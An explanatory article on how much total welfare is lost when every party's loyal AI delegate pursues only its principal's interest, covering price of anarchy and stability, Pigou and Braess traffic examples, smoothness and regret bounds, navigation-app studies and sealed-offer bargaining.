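# Efficiency losses when every party deploys a self-interested AI delegate

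## What does it mean to compare loyal AI delegates with a planner?

An AI agent built on a large language model (LLM, a model trained on text) can search, book, bid and bargain for the person or firm that runs it. As more people use such agents, they will compete more often for the same things. Suppose a clinic releases eight appointments every Monday, and twenty patients each have an agent trying to book one. Each agent tries to book the earliest slot that suits its own patient, and some book a second slot in case the first falls through. None of them considers how badly the other patients need an appointment. A receptionist who knew all twenty patients would hand out the slots differently, and the patients as a group would probably be better off.

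The patients are the *principals*, the people or firms the agents act for. Each agent is a *delegate*, which acts for one principal and can commit that principal to a choice or a deal. A *loyal* delegate pursues only its own principal's interest. The receptionist plays the part of the *planner*, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone to maximize total welfare.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, also mention appointment slots, which the agents of well-resourced users might monopolise. They argue that agents can each serve their own objective competently and still produce an inefficient result together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, call this a problem of cooperation and distinguish it from a problem of control, in which an agent does not act on its principal's preferences. Loyalty in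 the sense used here rules out a delegate with the wrong aim but does not address problems of cooperation.

### Two delegates and one booking page

The smallest case has two patients, Ana and Ben. Each patient's delegate can hold one slot or several until its patient decides. No one else can use a held slot, so holding several shortens that patient's wait and lengthens the other's. The numbers below are invented and show each patient's wait in days.

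| | Ben's delegate holds one | Ben's delegate holds several |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's delegate holds one** | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana 5, Ben 1 |
| **Ana's delegate holds several** | Ana 1, Ben 5 | Ana 4, Ben 4 |

If Ana's delegate holds several slots instead of one, her wait falls from 2 days to 1 when Ben's delegate holds one, and from 5 days to 4 when Ben's delegate holds several. Ana saves a day either way, so a loyal delegate holds several. The same reasoning applies to Ben's delegate, so both principals wait 4 days, when both could have waited 2 if each delegate had held one slot.

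Each switch to holding several saves one principal a day but makes the other lose three. Economists call this loss an *externality*, an effect on someone other than the chooser for which the chooser neither pays nor is paid. The result is also an *equilibrium*, meaning that no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

A planner would have each delegate hold one slot, for a total of 4 days. The equilibrium total is 8 days, so the ratio of the equilibrium total to the planner's is 2. (*Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) begins with a Prisoner's Dilemma that has the same totals.) Neither delegate has made a mistake, and both can read the whole table. The entire loss occurs because both delegates are loyal and the rules let them hold as many slots as they like.

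### The worst equilibrium and the best one

The general version of this ratio is the *price of anarchy*. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, introduced it in a conference paper of 1999, under the name "coordination ratio", as a way to measure what a network loses when no authority directs its traffic. They wanted to isolate the cost of missing coordination from the cost of missing information and of limited computing power. Where the parties bear costs, the definition is:

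price of anarchy = total cost in the worst equilibrium ÷ lowest possible total cost

When the parties make gains, one can instead divide the planner's best total by the total in the worst equilibrium, so that 1 always means no loss and larger numbers mean larger losses. The price of anarchy for a class of games is the ratio in the worst game of that class.

The word "worst" matters because a game can have several equilibria with very different total costs. In an example from Roughgarden and Tardos, here with ten users, everyone needs a connection between the same two points and can choose a link that costs 10 or one that costs just over 1. The users of a link split its cost equally. If all ten use the expensive link, each pays 1, and nobody switches because a user who switched alone would pay the cheap link's full cost of just over 1. If all ten use the cheap link, each pays about a tenth,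 and nobody switches then either. The price of anarchy is roughly 10 because it is calculated from the first equilibrium, even though the second is far better.

The *price of stability* is the same ratio, but with the best equilibrium instead of the worst, and here it is 1. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues explain the name in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. They describe the best equilibrium as the best solution that someone could propose to all users without any of them defecting. Similarly, a platform could recommend a choice to every AI delegate, and a loyal delegate would follow it as long as it could not do better by switching alone. The price of stability measures the loss that remains under the best such recommendation. A recommendation cannot help Ana and Ben, because their game has only one equilibrium, and both ratios equal 2.

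Defining these ratios does not establish how large they can get in whole classes of games. Both ratios also assume that the parties reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden (2015) writes in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that bounds on the price of anarchy are meaningful only if the parties do so, and LLM delegates may well settle on an outcome that is not an equilibrium.

*Efficiency* can be calculated for any outcome, including one the delegates reached by mistake, whether or not the condition holds. It is the realised *surplus* as a share of the *first-best*. The surplus is the gain that a deal or allocation creates over no deal, measured in money, points or, for Ana and Ben, days. The first-best is the largest total surplus possible if all relevant facts were known and everyone did as the planner asked. If a patient without a booking waits 10 days in the walk-in queue, the planner's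 choice saves each patient 8 days, or 16 in all, which is the first-best. The two delegates save each patient 6 days, or 12 in all, so efficiency is 12/16, or 75%.

### The same loss can give many different ratios

The waits in the equilibrium were double the planner's, yet efficiency was 75%. Both figures are correct. They measure the same behaviour from different zero points, and a few more zero points are just as easy to find:

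| What one counts for Ana and Ben | Planner | Equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days waited | 4 | 8 | 2.00 |
| Days waited, plus 20 days each for a referral beforehand | 44 | 48 | 1.09 |
| Days saved against a 10-day walk-in queue | 16 | 12 | 1.33 |
| Days saved against a 6-day walk-in queue | 8 | 4 | 2.00 |

The referral row is the most troubling. Neither delegate can change the 20-day delay, so it doesn't affect anyone's choice, but it makes the loss look negligible. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, raise this objection to the standard ratio in road traffic, where a fixed access road before the congested part has the same effect. They propose counting savings instead of costs, where a saving is how far a traveller's cost falls below the cost at which they would give up the trip. A fixed delay raises both costs by the same amount, so the saving doesn't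 change.

Even with this remedy, the ratio still depends on the choice of fallback, as the last two rows show. But the fallback is what happens to a patient without a booking, which is a fact about the clinic, whereas the modeler chooses whether to measure waiting time from the referral.

The comparison also depends on how one combines different people's savings. Adding them up assumes that a day, or a euro, counts the same for Ana as for Ben. Shilov and colleagues show that if each person's scale is arbitrary, one should multiply the savings instead, because rescaling anyone's units does not change how the product ranks outcomes. One can also look only at the person who saves least. The choice can reverse the conclusion. In their example with two travellers, a toll of 4 on a congested road raises the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 if one adds the savings, so the toll does harm. If one multiplies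 them, the ratio falls from 1.134 to 1.057, so the toll helps. If one looks only at the traveller who saves less, the ratio stays at 1.143.

Multiplying savings instead of adding them also produces higher ratios. Ana and Ben each keep three quarters of their possible savings, so the ratio is 1.33 for the sum and 1.78 for the product. The product ratio would keep growing with more patients in the same position. Ratios from two studies are therefore comparable only if both were calculated the same way.

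For bargaining, it is usually safer to report efficiency as a percentage than as a price of anarchy. *Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium in capacity allocation game for self-managed networks* (2012) notes that the price of anarchy requires all payoffs to have the same sign. If two delegates fail to agree, the surplus is zero and the ratio is infinite. If a delegate buys something worth less to its principal than it cost the seller, the surplus is negative. A percentage, such as 0% or −10%, can still be interpreted in both cases.

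### Whose welfare goes into the total

So far the total has covered only the principals, but the people most affected often have no delegate. In *Hotelling-Downs with Facility Synergy* (2026), for example, the players are facilities that choose where to locate, but the price of anarchy counts only the costs of their clients, who are not players.

The comparison depends on whose gains the planner counts. Suppose two shops have delegates that set prices, in whole euros, for an item that costs 4 to supply. Five buyers value it at 10 and another five at 6. Competition has brought both prices to 5, where neither shop gains by changing its price alone. All ten buyers buy, the shops earn 10 between them and the buyers gain 30. A planner who cared only about the shops would set the price at 10, sell to five buyers and earn 30. That is three times what the shops earn under competition, so by this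 standard competition looks very inefficient. A planner who also counted the buyers could achieve a total of at most 40, which competition already achieves, so the ratio is 1. If the delegates learned to keep prices at 10, the shops would earn 20 more, but the total gain to shops and buyers would fall by 10. A finding that delegates "cooperate well" can therefore be good or bad news, depending on whose gains were left out.

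### Three planners with different powers

The planner in these examples knows everything. *Resource Allocation under Asymmetric Information* observes that much of the literature on hidden information defines efficiency against this benchmark, but no real institution could match it in most markets. It helps to distinguish three planners. An *all-knowing planner* already has the facts, an *asking planner* must get them from the parties, and a *refusable planner* must ask too, and the parties may reject its decision.

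Say the clinic has one slot left, worth 100 euros to Ana and 20 to Ben. The all-knowing planner gives it to Ana, for a total of 100. The asking planner asks how urgent each case is. If answering is free, two loyal delegates both reply "very urgent", the planner tosses a coin, and the total is 60 on average. If the slot carries a fee of 30, Ben's delegate withdraws and Ana gets the slot. The fee only moves money from Ana to the clinic, so the total is again 100 and the asking planner does as well as the all-knowing one. When both sides of a bargain have private limits, however, the asking planner often does worse.

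Now suppose Ana could instead see a private doctor, which would be worth 75 to her after the bill. With the fee at 30, the clinic's slot leaves her only 70, so she refuses it. Ben will not pay 30 either, so the slot stays empty and the total falls to 75. Only a fee between 20 and 25 deters Ben without driving Ana away, and a refusable planner who does not know about the private doctor could easily set the fee outside that range.

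Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six concepts of efficiency, according to when each person's welfare is evaluated and whether the concept allows for people lying when it benefits them. They also give an example of a rule that meets the asking planner's standard of efficiency but that every party may vote to reject. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, compares parties who agree on a rule before they learn their private facts with parties who already know them, and finds that the second group may face further limits. Ana and Ben might both accept the fee when they register with the clinic, while they are healthy and don't know who will need care. On the day itself, one of them has a reason to object. A platform that sets its terms at sign-up is closer to the first situation, while an AI delegate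 whose instructions already include its principal's limits is closer to the second.

How much of a shortfall is recoverable depends on which planner the delegates are compared with. Suppose delegates reach 70% of the first-best in some market, and the best rule open to an asking planner reaches 85%. Then no rule could recover 15 of the missing 30 points as long as the parties pursue their own interests and keep their information private. Better rules or more skilful delegates could recover the other 15.

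### A planner is one comparison, people without AI another

People who worry about AI delegates often compare them with a planner, while people who sell them often compare them with the same principals searching and haggling for themselves. If delegates in that market reach 70% of the first-best, they fall 30% short of the planner whether or not they improve on what people achieve on their own. If people on their own reach only 50%, because they tire of searching after three offers, the delegates make them better off overall, but if people on their own reach 90%, the delegates make them worse off overall.

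In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) give theoretical reasons why AI delegates could produce better or worse outcomes than people acting for themselves. Agents that can check prices and research products with little effort push markets towards the textbook ideal, in which competition among self-interested parties leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. But a delegate has an imperfect picture of what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang in which an AI "clone" of each person searches an infinite pool of other clones for a good match. When the match depends on enough different traits, even small errors in the clones outweigh the benefit of the larger search, and people do better by meeting just two candidates in person.

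## How much can be lost when every delegate looks only after its own side?

Navigation apps have chosen routes for individual drivers for years, so road traffic is a well-documented case of loyal delegates competing for the same road space. A loyal app picks the fastest route for its own driver, regardless of the delay to others. For several kinds of road network, mathematicians have worked out exactly how much worse the resulting traffic can be than if a planner had chosen everyone's routes.

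### Two roads to the same place

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou imagined two parallel roads between the same two places. In the version in *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014), the first road takes the same time, say one hour, however many drivers use it. The second road slows down with congestion. It takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of all drivers who use it, so the trip is 6 minutes if a tenth of them do and an hour if all of them do.

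The second road never takes more than an hour, so a loyal app always sends its driver there. Everyone ends up on it and everyone needs an hour, which is the equilibrium. A planner would look at the average time instead:

average time = (1 − *x*) · 1 + *x* · *x* = 1 − *x* + *x*²

The average travel time is smallest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers then need 60 minutes and the other half need 30. The equilibrium average is one hour, so the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4, or 4/3. Compared with the planner's arrangement, the equilibrium makes half the drivers 30 minutes slower and nobody faster. But the planner's arrangement doesn't last if the apps are loyal, because each driver on the first road could save half an hour by switching.

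The loss arises because each app ignores the delay its driver causes others. A driver who joins the second road spends *x* hours on it and adds another *x* hours in total to the trips of the drivers already there. The planner counts both, so it stops adding drivers when 2*x* reaches the one hour that the other road takes. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) describes this ignored delay as the only essential difference between the planner's traffic and the drivers' own. A toll equal to the delay each driver causes others would make the two traffic patterns the same.

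### A shortcut that slows everyone down

Loyal delegates can also turn an improvement into a loss. The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered this with a network of four roads, where drivers can reach their destination through point V or point W. The route through V starts with a road that takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it, and ends with one that always takes an hour. The route through W has the same kinds of road in the opposite order. Half the drivers take each route, so everyone needs 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours, and a planner could not improve on that.

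Now suppose someone opens a link from V to W that takes no time. Drivers can use it to combine the two congestible roads, and since neither road ever takes more than an hour, no other route is faster. Every loyal app therefore chooses this route. Both congestible roads fill up, and everyone needs 1 + 1 = 2 hours, half an hour more than before the link opened. Switching back would not help any driver, because each of the old routes now takes 2 hours as well. The planner would leave the link empty, so the ratio is again 4/3. An app would change the network in the same way if it showed all its users a back street that only a few residents knew.

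Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modeled the main roads of three cities and looked for links whose closure would shorten trips. In Boston they closed each of 246 links in turn, with all traffic going from Harvard Square to Boston Common. Most closures made the trip longer, but six made it shorter. They found seven such links in London and twelve in New York, though a different start and destination can change the list.

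### How large the loss can get

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had studied a simpler setting in 1999, in which a few users share parallel links, each user may choose a link at random, and the planner wants to keep the load on the busiest link low. If two users with equal loads each toss a coin between two identical links, neither can do better by choosing differently, but half the time they pick the same link. The busiest link therefore carries 1.5 loads on average, while a planner could keep it at 1.

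Roughgarden and Tardos extended the question to networks of any shape, with any number of starts and destinations. They assumed many drivers, each too small to affect traffic alone. If the delay on every road is linear, meaning a fixed time plus an amount proportional to traffic, the total delay at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the planner's total. Pigou's two roads reach this limit, so the ratio cannot be higher in a larger or more complex network with linear delays.

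The limit rises to 5/2 when each player is large enough to congest a road by itself. Consider three delivery firms with one van each and six loading bays, A to F. Every van that uses a bay adds 10 minutes to the wait of each van there, including its own. Each firm can serve its customers with a short round or a long one:

| | Short round | Long round |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1** | A, D | B, C, E |
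| **Firm 2** | B, E | A, C, F |
| **Firm 3** | C, F | A, B, D |

If all three firms take the short round, no bay has more than one van and each firm waits 20 minutes. If all three take the long round, each firm waits 20 minutes at two bays and 10 at the third, or 50 in total. A firm that switched to its short round alone would find two other vans at one bay and one at the other, and would still wait 30 + 20 = 50 minutes. No firm gains by switching alone, so the long rounds are an equilibrium, with a total wait 2.5 times the planner's. The short rounds are also an equilibrium, so recommending them would be enough to remove the whole loss here.

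The limit is higher still when delay rises more steeply with traffic. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives the formulas for many small drivers. The limit is 3√3/(3√3 − 2), or about 1.63, when delay grows with the square of traffic, about 1.90 when it grows with the cube, and about 2.15 when it grows with the fourth power, which traffic engineers use in a standard formula. The limit keeps growing without bound as the power *p* increases, roughly in proportion to *p*/ln *p*.

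To see why, suppose the congestible road in Pigou's example takes *x*¹⁰ hours. Loyal apps still put everyone on it, and every trip still takes an hour. A planner would move only 21% of the drivers to the other road, and the remaining 79% would then need about five and a half minutes. The average would fall to 17 minutes, so the ratio is 3.5. When delays are steep, a few drivers too many can cause almost all the congestion, and a loyal app won't move its driver to the other road because that driver wouldn't get there any sooner.

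A different bound holds however steeply delays rise with traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the total delay at equilibrium is never more than a planner would need to move twice as much traffic through the same network, even when it is many times what the planner would need for the original traffic.

### A proof in three steps

Several of these limits follow from one short argument, which Roughgarden calls a smoothness argument. Let *s* be the outcome the delegates reach and *s*\* the planner's outcome. *C*ᵢ is the cost to principal *i*, and *C* is the total cost to all principals. The argument imagines that one delegate alone switches to the choice the planner would have given it, while all the others carry on as before. Call the resulting cost to its principal the *solo-switch cost*. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes *s* and *s*\*,

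sum of all solo-switch costs ≤ λ · *C*(*s*\*) + μ · *C*(*s*)

If λ and μ are small, the other parties' choices can do only limited harm to a delegate that makes the planner's choice. With μ below 1, the bound follows in three steps:

1. The total cost *C*(*s*) is the sum of the costs *C*ᵢ(*s*).
2. In an equilibrium no delegate gains by switching alone, so each *C*ᵢ(*s*) is at most that principal's solo-switch cost. *C*(*s*) is therefore at most the sum of all solo-switch costs.
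3. By smoothness, *C*(*s*) ≤ λ · *C*(*s*\*) + μ · *C*(*s*). Moving the last term to the left gives (1 − μ) · *C*(*s*) ≤ λ · *C*(*s*\*), so

*C*(*s*) / *C*(*s*\*) ≤ λ / (1 − μ)

What remains is to find λ and μ for a given kind of game. Take a road whose delay is *a* times its traffic plus a fixed time *b*. Let *z* be its traffic in the equilibrium and *y* its traffic under the planner. A small driver who switches to this road alone finds a delay of *az* + *b*, so the solo-switch costs on this road add up to (*az* + *b*)*y*. Because (*y* − *z*/2)² cannot be negative, *zy* is at most *y*² + *z*²/4. It follows that

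(*az* + *b*)*y* ≤ (*ay* + *b*)*y* + ¼(*az* + *b*)*z*

The first term on the right is the road's cost under the planner, and the second is a quarter of its cost in equilibrium. Summing over all the roads gives λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, so the bound is 1 ÷ (1 − 1/4) = 4/3.

A large player such as a van adds to the congestion it meets, so its delay after switching alone can be as high as *a*(*z* + 1) + *b*. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias noticed that *y*(*z* + 1) is at most (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*² for all nonnegative whole numbers *y* and *z*. This gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the bound is (5/3) ÷ (2/3) = 5/2. *Learning in Games* (2016) lists both pairs of parameters, and others for some auctions.

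### Delegates that keep learning and never settle

Some games have no equilibrium in which every party makes a definite choice, and even when one exists, computing it can be intractable. An introduction to Roughgarden's paper in Communications of the ACM cites Kamal Jain's remark that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either.

The smoothness argument needs much less than an equilibrium. It uses the equilibrium only in step 2, and only to rule out that a delegate would gain from switching to the planner's choice. Roughgarden saw that the argument still works if such a switch would not have paid *on average*, over many rounds. The relevant quantity is a delegate's *regret*: its average cost minus the average cost it would have had if it had made the best single choice in every round, with everyone else acting as they did. In each round, a delegate's cost is its solo-switch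 cost plus whatever it lost by not switching, and on average that loss is at most its regret. Averaging the three steps over all rounds gives

average total cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · *C*(*s*\*) + (sum of all regrets)/(1 − μ)

Simple learning methods push regret towards zero whatever the other parties do. The last term then disappears, and the bound for learning agents is the same as for equilibria, even if the agents never stop changing their choices.

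Roughgarden gives an example with four players and six roads, where a road's delay equals the number of players on it. If each player has a road to itself, each has a delay of 1, which is both the planner's outcome and an equilibrium. If the players instead use roads 1, 3 and 5 in one round and roads 2, 4 and 6 in the next, taking turns to be the two who share a road, their average delay is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. A player who had stayed on one road throughout would have met one other player on average in half the rounds and nobody in the rest, so its average delay would also have been 1.5. All four players therefore have zero regret, yet their average delay is 50% higher than it needs to be. The bound of 5/2 applies to this cycle even though play never settles.

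The formula also shows how much mistakes weaken the guarantee. With linear delays and many small drivers, μ is 1/4, so if each app's choices leave its driver with 3 minutes of regret, the guarantee weakens by 4 minutes per driver. If apps settle on routes up to 10% slower than the fastest one available to each driver, the limit rises from 1.33 to 1.52. Experiments with LLM agents in two-road games provide direct evidence on whether LLM delegates have low regret.

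The argument doesn't cover every game. In Roughgarden's counterexample, each party decides which links to build, and all of them incur an infinite cost if the network becomes disconnected. If one party alone switches to the planner's choice, the network may become disconnected, so no finite λ and μ exist. Other methods give useful bounds for the equilibria of such games, but those bounds need not hold for delegates that are still learning.

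### Estimates for real cities

Youn and colleagues made an early estimate with real street maps. They took the length and number of lanes of each road from the maps, assumed that delays grow with the tenth power of traffic, and calculated the equilibrium and the planner's traffic for different volumes. In Boston, the ratio of equilibrium travel time to the planner's peaked at 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour between the two points. The peak was 1.24 in London and 1.28 in New York. They write that Boston's drivers waste 30% of their travel time, but the drivers take 30% longer than under the planner, which means they waste about 23% of the time they spend. The highest possible ratio for tenth-power delays is 3.5, far above the peak in any of the three cities. However, all the traffic in each calculation had the same start and destination, unlike traffic in a real city.

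In Singapore, tens of thousands of students carried sensors that recorded their trips to school. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) uses these data to estimate an empirical price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22, with marked differences between means of transport. Median regret was 4 minutes 40 seconds. According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), this estimate is an upper limit on the ordinary price of anarchy, so the true ratio is probably lower.

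*Understanding congested travel in urban areas* compares five cities and attributes 15–30% of the minutes lost in congestion to selfish routing. This percentage is not directly comparable with the Boston figure because it is a share of the congestion delay, which is only part of a trip. The loss was 2.1 minutes per commuter in Lisbon and 2.6 in Rio de Janeiro. A more recent calculation for Zurich, by Shilov and colleagues, covers 14,178 trips on a simplified network of 525 roads. Even without tolls, the ratio depended on how the calculation compared one traveller's costs with another's.

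These estimates suggest that selfish routing in real cities adds between a few per cent and about 30% to the travel time drivers would have if a planner chose every route. The upper end comes from a single pair of places at the worst traffic volume. All the estimates rely on a model for the planned travel times, because no city has ever let a planner choose every route. They also mix drivers with and without apps.

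### What happens as more drivers use navigation apps

Better information helps each driver, but it moves traffic towards the equilibrium, which may be further from the planner's solution than the earlier traffic pattern was. Suppose that nobody knows about the congestible road in Pigou's example, so everyone needs an hour, until a share *r* of drivers get an app that sends them down it. The average time is then 1 − *r* + *r*² hours, which falls to 45 minutes when half the drivers have the app and climbs back to an hour when all of them do. Until everyone has the app, its users are faster than other drivers, so each driver without it has a reason to get it.

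Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, found a similar pattern in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated the morning's trips from GPS data and requested routes for them from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom services. They raised the share of drivers following a service from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, with ten runs at each. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge.

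In heavy traffic, CO₂ emissions per vehicle fell as the first drivers adopted a service, but the effect of further adoption depended on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them. In Florence, the benefit peaked at 70–80% adoption and then shrank. In Rome, it peaked at 20–70% adoption, depending on the service, and averaged only 3.29%. Beyond certain levels of adoption, four of the six services in Rome led to higher emissions than using no service, by up to 9.10% for Bing Maps. At full adoption, drivers also used 4–7% fewer different roads in Milan and 10–14% fewer in Florence and Rome. TomTom's "eco" routes followed the same pattern, although the service takes account of each driver's fuel consumption.

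Cornacchia and colleagues did not compare their results with a planner's, so their figures are not prices of anarchy. They also requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and could not react to the simulated jams. They expect the concentration to get worse when apps and traffic respond to each other. That is plausible, but live data could also relieve it, since an app that detects a jam sends its driver elsewhere.

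Two models suggest that live route information can make traffic worse. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) combines a mathematical model of two routes with a detailed traffic simulation. When drivers usually follow the app, their choices approach the equilibrium, and a high share of app users is likely to make the average trip longer. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, show that traffic may not settle. The apps send drivers to the emptier highway until it fills up, then send the next drivers to the other one, so congestion swings between the two.

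Studies disagree about whether the apps move traffic onto major roads or off them. In a simulation in *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017), drivers without apps mostly stay on the freeway, and growing app use pushes traffic onto city streets. In the simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome, the apps pulled traffic onto major roads, whose share of emissions in Florence rose from 18% to 36%. The first model assumes that habit keeps drivers without an app on the freeway, while the other assumes that imperfect knowledge scatters them over side streets, which probably explains the different results. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss of Efficiency Caused by Agents' Uncoordinated Routing in Transport Networks*, found that a planner would move traffic off a small number of highways and onto nearby city roads. Apps could therefore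 bring a city closer to the planner's solution or take it further away, depending on which way they move traffic. Google's simulation of its own routing in Salt Lake City, which Cornacchia and colleagues cite, found a 6.5% reduction in average travel time.

An app could do much better if its users accepted slightly slower routes. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, place several copies of Pigou's two roads one after another. With ten copies, loyal apps keep everyone on the congestible roads and the trip takes 10 hours. Suppose the app instead divides the drivers into ten equal groups, each of which takes the uncongested road in a different copy. Every congestible road then carries 90% of the drivers and takes 0.9 hours, so each driver needs 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. A driver who ignored the app could finish in 9 hours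 by taking every congestible road. Each driver's route is about 1% slower than the fastest one available, but 9% faster than when every app was loyal.

The same tolerance can do harm if nobody uses it well. Cheng and Jiang prove that, when delays are linear, allowing routes up to 1% slower than the fastest can raise or lower the total delay by about 10%. In networks with a single start and destination and no Braess-style cross-links, it can raise the total by at most 1%.

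### Why typical losses are smaller than the bound

Pigou's roads reach the limit of 4/3 at exactly one level of traffic. If the number of drivers changes and the roads stay the same, the ratio falls:

| Traffic (1 = original level) | Total hours in equilibrium | Total hours under the planner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
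| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 4.75 | 1.05 |

In light traffic, drivers barely slow one another down, so a loyal app causes other drivers almost no delay. In heavy traffic, the congestible road is full and most drivers have to use the other one anyway, so the ratio falls even though the loss stays at a quarter of an hour's worth of total driving time. Youn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in artificial networks with linear delays, and *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) cites proofs that the ratio approaches 1 at both extremes for broad classes of delay. However, *When is selfish routing bad?* constructs networks of parallel roads in which the ratio keeps rising and falling as traffic grows and never comes close to 1.

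Worst cases also rely on unrealistic differences between routes. One of Pigou's roads takes no time when it is empty, so the other is infinitely slower by comparison. Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, recalculated the limits for drivers who ignore any route that would take more than twice as long as the shortest on empty roads. Close to 80% of the commuters they tracked in Singapore fit this description. For fourth-power delays, the limit falls from 2.15 to 1.70, and to 1.37 if the alternative routes share no junctions. The earlier conclusion that the shape of the network doesn't affect the limit therefore holds only if drivers consider every detour, or if they consider only routes that are equally long on empty roads.

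A worst-case bound holds without any measurement, so it is useful even to someone who doesn't know the network or next year's traffic. It cannot predict the loss in a particular city, and it holds only for the class of games for which someone has proved it. The 4/3 bound didn't apply to Ana and Ben's delegates, who doubled the waiting time in a game with two players and no roads. Many of the things AI delegates will compete for also have sharper limits than a road. When nine patients want the clinic's eight slots, one goes without and the other eight are unaffected. This is closer to the steep delays, where the ratio has no ceiling, than to the linear ones.

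## Why do delegates miss good deals when each side's limits are private?

Losses on the roads occur even though navigation apps have the travel time for every route. In bargaining, by contrast, each side usually keeps its limit private. Suppose Ana wants to sell an electric bicycle and Ben wants to buy it. Ana tells only her delegate the lowest price she would accept, and Ben tells only his delegate the highest price he would pay. If Ben's limit is higher than Ana's, any price in between makes both of them better off. The surplus is the difference between the two limits, and the price only determines how they share it.

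Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,200 euros, and both delegates know this. Ana's limit is 400 euros, and her delegate can make one final offer. If it asks for 400, Ben accepts two times out of three, but Ana gains nothing from the sale. If it asks for 800, Ben accepts one time in three and Ana then gains 400 euros, so her average gain is about 133 euros. No other price gives her a higher average gain, so a loyal delegate asks for 800.

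Economists call this *shading*, where the seller's side asks for more than its limit or the buyer's side bids less than its limit. Here it prevents a deal whenever Ben's limit lies between 400 and 800, even though both sides would have gained. Averaged over all possible limits, efficiency is 75% when one side makes a final offer.

### Two shaded offers

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed what happens when both sides can shade. Each delegate submits a sealed offer. If Ben's bid is at least as high as Ana's ask, Ana sells at the average of the two, and otherwise there is no deal. Let *v* be Ben's limit and *c* Ana's, both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 1,200 euros. In the equilibrium that economists usually study, the offers are

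Ben's bid = ⅔*v* + 1/12

Ana's ask = ⅔*c* + 1/4

To check Ben's side, note that Ana's ask is then equally likely to be anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12. Suppose Ben's delegate raises its bid *b* by a tiny amount. It gains the deals in which Ana asks for slightly more than *b*, each worth *v* − *b* to Ben. But the price also rises by half the increase in every deal he would have made anyway, which covers all asks from 1/4 to *b*. The gain and the cost are equal when

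*v* − *b* = ½(*b* − 1/4), so *b* = ⅔*v* + 1/12

The same reasoning works for Ana's delegate, which faces bids from 1/12 to 3/4. Its best ask *a* satisfies *a* − *c* = ½(3/4 − *a*), so *a* = ⅔*c* + 1/4. Each rule is the best reply to the other. (When Ben's limit is below 1/4, the formula gives a bid above his limit, but Ana never asks for that little, so he never has to pay it.)

The bid reaches the ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4, or 300 euros. Suppose Ben would pay up to 900 euros and Ana would accept 720. Ben's delegate bids 700 and Ana's asks for 780, so Ben and Ana lose a deal worth 180 euros. With honest offers, they would have agreed on 810 and gained 90 euros each. But honesty isn't an equilibrium, because if Ana's delegate always asked for her true limit, Ben's delegate would do best by bidding only 600.

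To find the average loss, let *g* be the gap between Ben's limit and Ana's. Small positive gaps are more common than large ones, with probability density 1 − *g*. The expected surplus is therefore

first-best: ∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from 0 to 1 = 1/6

equilibrium: ∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

Efficiency is 9/64 ÷ 1/6 = 27/32, or about 84%. Ana and Ben gain an average of €169 per meeting instead of €200. The delegates miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile deals, but these have the smallest gains, so only 16% of the surplus is lost.

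### The same rules can produce much worse results

The sealed-offer game has many other equilibria. For example, both delegates might treat 600 euros as the only acceptable price. Ben's delegate bids 600 if he would pay that much and 0 otherwise, while Ana's asks for 600 if she would accept it and 1,200 otherwise. Neither delegate gains by changing its strategy alone, and efficiency is 75%. In another equilibrium, Ben's delegate always bids 0 and Ana's always asks for 1,200, so they never trade. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria, with efficiency ranging from the best possible under these rules to zero.

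The price of anarchy is therefore infinite, and the 84% is for the best equilibrium, which a platform could recommend. People seem to come close to that equilibrium without a recommendation. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which subjects captured a large part of the gains and made offers broadly like those in the formulas above.

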